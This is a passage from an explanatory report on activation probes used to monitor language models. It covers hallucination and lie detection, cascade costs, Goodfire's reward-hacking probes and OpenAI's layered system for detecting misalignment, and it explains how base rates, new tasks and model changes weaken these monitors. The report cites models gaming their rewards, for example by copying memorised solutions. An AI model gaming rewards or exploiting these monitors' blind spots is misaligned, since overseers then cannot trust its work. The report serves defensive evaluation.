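mistakes. Sending more prompts to the language model would then make matters worse, because it would start to overrule correct decisions by the probe. The researchers found such a turning point for each language model they tried. Flash was also a better second stage than the larger Pro at every level of cost.

The cascade's advantage is less certain than the figures suggest. The margins of error overlap for most settings, and the researchers found the best setting by plotting results on the test data, which slightly favours the cascade. The share of prompts sent on to Flash is also unclear, because an appendix gives about 3%, not 8%, for the same setting. If every prompt costs the same to judge, sending on 8% costs about a twelfth as much as having Flash judge everything, and sending on 3% costs about a thirty-third. The paper also mentions a cascade that beats Flash at a fiftieth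 of the cost, which may be a different setting.

### Keeping a running score

Although these probes read prompts, Kramár and colleagues worked out how an attention probe could follow an answer as the model writes it. The formula for attention seems to require going back over every earlier token each time a new one arrives. In fact, each head only has to remember its average so far, A, and the total weight so far, Z. When a token arrives with weight e^s and value v, the head updates them:

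new Z = Z + e^s

new A = A + (e^s / new Z) × (v − A)

Suppose a legal answer has an average of 0.1 and a total weight of 300 when the last digit of a false citation arrives, with a weight of 100 and a value of 0.9. The new total is 400, so the average rises to

0.1 + (100/400) × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.3.

The service can then discard the token's activations. For ten heads, it stores 20 numbers per conversation instead of the 9.8 megabytes of activations for a 600-token answer. In practice, the software stores the logarithm of Z because Z can grow too large to represent. For the rolling attention probe, it also stores the scores of the last 10 tokens and the highest average so far.

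This makes scoring long answers affordable, but the researchers did not test whether any of their probes could correctly flag an answer partway through.

### Goodfire's monitors for cheating

Goodfire, the company behind Prasad and colleagues' hallucination probes, also builds probes for reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it scores well on a task without doing the task as intended. On a coding test, for example, it may copy a solution from memory after being told to work one out. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, across three open models and three benchmarks of multi-step tasks.

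The researchers found a direction associated with hacking by subtracting the average activations on one group of simple synthetic code examples from those on another. To see what the direction represents, they looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described computers that manufacturers had designed to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a program that hid information in images to cheat at its task. Goodfire takes this as evidence that the direction represents cheating in general rather than a quirk of the code examples. But both passages only describe cheating, so a monitor that relied on this direction alone could raise false alarms on outputs that merely mention it, as could a monitor that checked the Jacobian lens for "secretly".

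According to the company, its probes worked well on data unlike their training examples and caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors had missed. It says that using a second language model as a judge is slow and prohibitively expensive at the scale on which such models now run. The company also told Latent Space, a technology podcast and newsletter, that probes add little delay and don't require hosting another large model.

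In October 2026, Goodfire reported that its probes for Kimi K3, one of the three open models, cost about $185 per million exchanges, compared with $5,420 and $200,000 for external monitors. It said the probes added under 2% to response time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in these comparisons, and the cost gap depends on which external monitors it chose and how long the exchanges were.

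Arithmetic accounts for little of the $185. If an exchange had 1,000 tokens and the vectors were as long as those of the 70-billion-parameter model, a linear probe would need about 16 trillion operations for a million exchanges, which a data-centre chip could do in seconds. Most of the money presumably pays for slower generation and for the servers and software around the probe.

### Probes as OpenAI's first layer

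OpenAI uses activation probes to monitor its own models' work inside the company. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for catching models that act without authorisation or against the company's intentions. The probes are layer 0, followed by a language-model reviewer, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people.

This order is like a longer version of the Gemini cascade. The more harmless activity a probe keeps from reaching later layers, the more money it saves. If the probes passed on 8% of the activity, for example, the reviewer would have 92% less to read, but there would be no saving if the reviewer had to read everything anyway.

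The later layers probably account for nearly all of the computing power that monitoring uses. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring as a whole adds about 20% to its use of computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A linear probe's share of that would be far too small to notice.

### What carries over to false statements

These systems monitor for misuse, hacking or cheating rather than false statements. The overhead of reading activations also applies to a probe for invented citations, because it multiplies the same vectors by a different set of weights.

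The accuracy figures don't carry over to detecting falsehoods. Kramár and colleagues came closest to testing for falsehood in an experiment on the small open model Gemma-2-9B, where they trained and tested their designs on several public datasets, including TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, AlphaEvolve's design had a typical AUC of 0.95, the attention probe 0.94, and a plain linear classifier from earlier research 0.93. The researchers' own linear probe reached only 0.79, probably because they had tuned their training software for larger probes. An operator could therefore lose more accuracy by training a simple probe badly than it would gain from a better design. The training and test data also came from the same source, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the probes would perform on unfamiliar questions.

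Long answers cause the same problem as long inputs. Averaging token scores hides a single falsehood in a long answer, as the lie-detection example showed. Using the highest token score avoids this, but it will raise more false alarms in a long legal memo than in a short reply at the same threshold. Operators should therefore test a probe on answers as long as those the service produces.

Cascades need more adjustment. Gemini's cascade makes one decision per prompt, before the answer begins, so most users never wait for the language model. A monitor for false statements might have to decide about every sentence. If it sent 8% of sentences to a slower check, independently of each other, the chance that a 30-sentence answer would contain at least one would be

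1 − 0.92³⁰ ≈ 0.92.

Such an answer would contain 2.4 uncertain sentences on average. Stopping for 5 seconds at each would add 12 seconds, more than the 5 seconds the earlier example allowed for checking the whole finished answer. At 3%, the stops would add 4.5 seconds. The service could save time by letting the model keep writing during a check while holding back the new text. The second stage may also have to run a search, whereas a language model can often recognise a request for help with an attack just by reading it.

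Training data for detecting misuse is also easier to reuse than training data for detecting false answers. Google can reuse its labelled prompts for the next version of Gemini, because a request for help with a cyberattack remains one whichever model receives it. Probes for false answers can learn from text that another model wrote, because a false sentence stays false. But a new model makes different mistakes from the old one, so an operator who wants a probe to catch them has to collect the new model's answers and check their facts again.

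## How often would a monitor be wrong on real traffic?

Researchers usually test detectors on data that contains many falsehoods, while a live service may produce few. The share of flags that are correct, which determines how far anyone can trust a flag, depends on how common falsehoods are. Recall, the false positive rate and AUC do not, because recall is calculated only from false outputs, the false positive rate only from sound ones, and AUC from those two rates.

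### From recall to correct flags

For a given base rate, the share is

correct flags = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top of the fraction is the falsehoods that the detector flags, and the bottom is everything it flags. Take a recall of 70% at a false positive rate of 10%, roughly the best that Obeso and colleagues achieved on long answers, and suppose that 1% of entities are false. Out of 10,000 entities, the detector flags 70 of the 100 false ones and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones, so the share of correct flags is

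70/(70 + 990) ≈ 7%.

About 14 flags in 15 would fall on something true.

A lower false positive rate helps, but lies may be rarer than factual errors. The instruction-pair probe caught 73.2% of lies at a false positive rate of 1% after Cooney and colleagues corrected its threshold. The table applies those rates to 100,000 replies.

| Base rate | Lies flagged | Honest replies flagged | Correct flags |
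|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reply in 100 | 732 | 990 | 43% |
| 1 reply in 1,000 | 73 | 999 | 7% |

Half the flags would be correct at the lower base rate only if the false positive rate fell to about 0.07% with no loss of recall. Even confirming such a rate is hard, because 1,000 honest replies would produce less than one false alarm on average.

A second check on the flagged replies is more practical. Suppose it confirms the flags on 90% of the lies and 5% of the honest replies. In the bottom row, it would confirm the flags on 66 of the 73 lies and 50 of the 999 honest replies, so 57% of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. The gain is smaller if both tend to flag the same honest replies.

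Many studies report only the AUC. It gives a rough recall if the scores of true and false items follow two bell curves of equal width:

recall = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) + Φ⁻¹(false positive rate))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For an AUC of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 10%, the formula gives a recall of 70%, close to the 72% that Obeso and colleagues measured at that AUC. The next table assumes that 1% of items are false.

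| AUC | Recall at 10% false positives | Correct flags | Recall at 1% false positives | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 85% | 8% | 50% | 34% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 7% | 30% | 23% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 4% | 13% | 11% |
| 0.70 | 29% | 3% | 6% | 5% |
| 0.60 | 18% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

So a detector with an AUC of 0.95, which would count as excellent in most papers, raises mostly false alarms at both settings, and at the stricter one it also misses half of the errors.

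*HALP* (2026) tested probes on eight models that answer questions about images. The probes predicted hallucinations before the model wrote its first token, with an AUC above 0.89 for seven of the models. At the thresholds with the best F1 scores, they caught 57% to 80% of the hallucinations, but only 48% to 57% of their flags were correct. On a service where errors were rarer than in that test, the same thresholds would make an even smaller share of the flags correct.

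### How often current models are wrong

The 1% above is only an illustration, and published hallucination rates can't always replace it directly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law and health, lists hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. These rates are wrong answers as a share of the questions that a model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. Estimating how often a monitor would be wrong requires wrong answers as a share of all the answers given.

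Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% of the benchmark's questions right, and its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is 46. It therefore gets about 22% wrong, or 24% of those it answers, ignoring partial answers. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, gets about 5% of all questions wrong, or 7% of those it answers. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy.

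Data closer to ordinary use is older. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of models from 2025, shows incorrect-claim rates of 4.5% for GPT-5 Thinking and 12.7% for the earlier o3. Aigazine, a news site, reports lower figures from a later OpenAI system card, with 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking on prompts that imitated real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's two figures for GPT-5 Thinking differ by a factor of about four, so the prompts and grading may matter as much as the model.

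| Model and setting | Base rate | Correct flags at 70% recall and 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, hard questions | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, hard questions | 7% | 35% |
| gpt-5-thinking, ChatGPT traffic | 4.5% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, imitated traffic | 0.8% | 5% |

The last column assumes that a detector would work as well on these models as on the small open ones used to develop it, which nobody has shown.

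There is no public figure for how often the newest models produce false or deceptive outputs in ordinary traffic. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported errors, and warns that error rates there should be much higher than in production. Its tests of deception in coding also use tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty. The base rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for lies are therefore assumptions.

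### Fifty entities in one answer

An answer with 40 sound entities, as in the earlier example, almost always gets at least one false alarm if the detector flags one sound entity in ten. With 50 sound entities, the chance is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%,

provided the false alarms are independent. They probably aren't. A detector may distrust a whole subject because the names in it are obscure, and then it will flag many entities in some answers and few in others. The average stays at five false flags per answer, but they fall in fewer answers.

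| How false alarms are distributed | Correct answers with at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% for every entity, independently | 99.5% |
| 30% in a fifth of answers, 5% in the rest | 94% |
| 82% in a tenth of answers, 2% in the rest | 67% |
| Every entity in a tenth of answers, none in the rest | 10% |

Moderate dependence barely lowers the rate for answers, and only the extreme case at the bottom brings it down to the rate for entities. An operator can find where a service falls in this range by running the detector on complete answers that fact-checkers have found correct.

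A warning about the whole answer has the same problem. If 1% of entities are false and errors are independent, about 39% of 50-entity answers contain at least one false entity. A detector that flags 10% of sound entities would put a warning on nearly all answers, so the warning would be right about 40% of the time and give the reader almost no information. Errors may also cluster in practice. OpenAI's chart shows about 7.5 claims per gpt-5-thinking response, so independent errors at a rate of 4.5% per claim would affect 29% of responses. Only 4.8% of responses had a major error, so most errors were minor or fell in the same few responses.

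A newer model's individual claims can be more reliable without its whole answers improving as much. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT 5.5* that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct in OpenAI's test, but that it also made many more of them, which increases the chance that at least one is false.

To warn about no more than 10% of correct 50-entity answers, the detector could flag only about 0.2% of correct entities, again assuming independence. At that threshold, it would catch far fewer false entities. But an answer with several false entities gives it more than one chance. If it has a 30% chance of catching each of three false entities, it has a 66% chance of catching at least one. A threshold for whole answers therefore suits decisions such as whether to send an answer to a human reviewer, while highlighting or deleting particular words requires a threshold for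 individual entities.

A fixed threshold also gives different false-alarm rates for short and long answers. A threshold that warns about 10% of correct answers with 50 entities would warn about only 1% of correct answers with five. Long prompts caused similar problems for some of the Gemini probes. A service can set separate thresholds for short and long answers, but if it streams an answer, it has to choose a threshold before it knows how long the answer will be.

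### New subjects and new tasks

All these calculations assume that recall and the false positive rate stay the same once the monitor is deployed. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues tested this in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), using linear probes trained on seven datasets and three small open models. Probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions worked on other such sets, but probes trained on biology or mathematics did not work well on the other datasets, nor did probes trained on those datasets work well on biology or mathematics.

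The researchers compared the probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular:

similarity = (w₁·w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

Most pairs scored below 0.5, but two general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and NQ, scored above 0.7. More similar probes also transferred better, but similarity accounted for only 35% of the variation in performance loss, so it is at most part of the explanation.

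Even when trained on six datasets, probes did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset. A single probe trained on all seven performed nearly as well as the specialised probes.

*DRIFT* (2026) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that operators can train one detector and use it on varied queries without retraining. Its detector, trained on one of four question-answering datasets and tested on the others, mostly had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.93 when it read both question and answer. With the question alone, the range was 0.72 to 0.88. Four datasets are too few to support such a broad conclusion. By the earlier formula, an AUC of 0.72 also means a recall of only about 32% at a false positive rate of 10%, less than half the recall at an AUC of 0.90.

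A probe can lose more accuracy when the reason a model says something false changes than when the subject changes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of data used to train them, and they transferred well among five types of true and false statements. But they failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Another probe was trained on "expectation-inverted" lies, in which, judging by the name, the prompt calls for a false answer. It had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, which means it ranked true and false statements the wrong way round most of the time. A probe trained on all the types did well on all of them.

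The two studies differ on whether a general direction for truth exists, but both support including every kind of task the service handles in the training data. Small changes in wording can also make probes less accurate. Azizian and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which adding negations, as in "Mount Everest is not in Peru", reduced probes' accuracy by about 20%. They also cite work on reasoning tasks, where probes transferred between similar datasets but failed when the type of reasoning changed.

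Detectors that read other models' text also depend on their training data. Min and colleagues trained one on GPT-4o-mini's mathematical solutions. It worked on solutions from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but less well on those from Gemini 2.0 Flash. After testing it on programming tasks, they concluded that it needed a wider range of training examples.

### New languages

A service may receive questions in dozens of languages, but most labelled data is in English. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested three detection methods on four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Two of the methods, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, compare several sampled answers. The third is a small network that reads activations or attention at the first token of the answer, and it did better than the other two in all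 five languages.

On three sets of factual questions, detection networks trained on English attention data lost 20% to 38% of their AUC on average in the four other languages. For questions about capitals, the AUC fell from 0.80 in English to about 0.52 in Urdu, which is close to guessing. Training on all five languages recovered most of the loss. In Urdu, the AUC rose to 0.67, compared with 0.70 for a network trained on Urdu alone.

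The base rate of errors also varies by language. Llama-70B answered 86% of the English questions about capitals correctly, but only about 31% of the Urdu ones. If an operator retrained the detector to have 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate in both languages, 53% of its flags in English would be correct, and it would miss four errors per 100 answers. In Urdu, 94% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 21 errors per 100 answers. A rising share of correct flags can therefore mean that the model is getting worse and users are seeing more errors.

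Text that mixes two languages caused smaller losses. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) took probes trained on English or Hindi and tested them on Hinglish, a mixture of the two. In 10 of 12 conditions, their AUC was within 0.05 of that of probes trained on Hinglish. But the probes unexpectedly did better in Hindi than in English, which may reflect something about the test sentences other than their truth.

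### When the model changes

Each of a probe's weights applies to a particular position in a model's activation vector. If two of these positions were swapped and the rest of the network changed to match, the model would write exactly the same text, but the probe would apply its weights to the wrong numbers. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to arrange their activations in the same order, and their vectors may not even have the same length.

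The best place to read also varies. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, trained separate probes for many combinations of layer and token in three models. When they read Llama-3-8B at the position that worked best for Mistral-7B, the AUC was about 7 points lower than at Llama's own best position, and the same was true for Qwen2.5-7B. (A point is 0.01 of AUC.)

A smaller update may do less damage to a probe. Prasad and colleagues' hallucination probe caught almost as many false claims after the model was trained further as it had before. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that the directions for sycophantic lies and ordinary falsehoods were less alike in chat models than in their base models. An operator therefore can't assume that a probe still works just because the new version has the same architecture.

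Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed a detector, ACT-ViT, that operators can partly reuse. It treats the activations from a whole answer like an image, with layers as rows, tokens as columns and the numbers in each vector as colours. An answer of 512 tokens from a model with 50 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers would take up about 0.2 gigabytes, so the method first shrinks it:

1. Pooling keeps the highest values from neighbouring layers and tokens, which leaves a grid of 8 by 100.
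2. An adapter, one matrix for each language model, converts every vector in the grid to a shared length and format.
3. A vision transformer, a type of network developed for images, reads the grid in patches and produces one score for the answer.

Only the adapter is specific to one language model. To test reuse, the researchers trained the detector on two of the three models, froze the transformer and trained a new adapter for the third. The detector beat the best earlier method in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and its AUC was 2.1 points higher on average across all 15. In the blog post *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, Fabrizio and Guy compare this to ordinary probing, since the operator still trains only one linear layer but attaches it to a much more powerful detector.

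The new adapter still needs labelled answers from the new model. In one experiment, ACT-ViT beat a probe trained on 10,000 labelled answers using only about 1,000. However, ACT-ViT had already been trained on the same model's answers to other datasets, so the result shows that it needs fewer labelled answers for a new task, but not whether the same holds for a new model. All three models were also similar in size, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

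ACT-ViT takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second per answer, but it scores the answer as a whole and so can't flag a citation partway through. In a later comparison on TriviaQA, in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026), ACT-ViT beat the paper's own method by 1.1 points on one model and 3.1 on another. However, training ACT-ViT required storing 106 to 122 gigabytes of activations per model, compared with 29 to 33 for the paper's method.

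An operator who reuses a detector still has to test it again, which takes a lot of checking when false entities are rare. If 1% of entities are false, the operator has to check about 10,000 to find 100 false ones. Even then, a measured recall of 70% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

### What a missed error and a false alarm cost

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Scoreboards that count only correct answers score a wrong answer the same as no answer, which can hide large differences in error rates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined the rest. Per 1,000 questions, the more cautious model gives 20 fewer right answers and 490 fewer wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does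 more than about 4% as much harm as a right answer does good.

For a monitor, let p be the probability that a statement is false given its score. Flagging it reduces the expected harm if

p × (harm of a missed error) > (1 − p) × (harm of a false alarm).

Suppose a missed error does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm in a medical service, and 5 times as much in casual chat. The medical service should then flag a statement when p is above 1/51 (about 2%), and the chat service when p is above 1/6 (about 17%).

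The probe's score overstates p if falsehoods were more common in its training data than in real traffic. Suppose half the training examples were false, and a score of 0.9 correctly meant odds of 9 to 1 that a training example was false. On traffic where 1% of statements are false, the odds for the same score are 99 times lower, or 1 to 11, so p is only about 8%. The medical service should flag a statement with that score and the chat service should not, because their thresholds on the probe's original scale are about 0.66 and 0.95, respectively.

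The next table shows the total harm per 10,000 statements for a detector with an AUC of 0.90, again assuming that 1% of statements are false. A false alarm counts as one unit of harm.

| Setting | Missed errors | False alarms | Harm, medical service | Harm, casual chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 0 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 1% false positives | 70 | 99 | 3,599 | 449 |
| 10% false positives | 30 | 990 | 2,490 | 1,140 |

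The medical service does best with the loose threshold. For casual chat, the loose threshold is worse than no monitor, and the strict one is only slightly better than no monitor. If a missed error did less than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, the chat service would do better without the monitor.

These figures suit a medical service that highlights flagged statements or looks them up. Deleting a correct warning about a drug interaction could injure a patient, so deletion needs a much higher threshold. Even with highlighting, 14 flags in 15 are wrong at the loose setting, and a doctor who notices this may stop checking them.

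The best threshold also changes as models make fewer false statements. If 0.1% of statements were false, the loose threshold would be better than the strict one only when a missed error did more than about 225 times as much harm as a false alarm. The medical service in the example would then do better with the strict threshold, even with the same detector and the same harm from each mistake.
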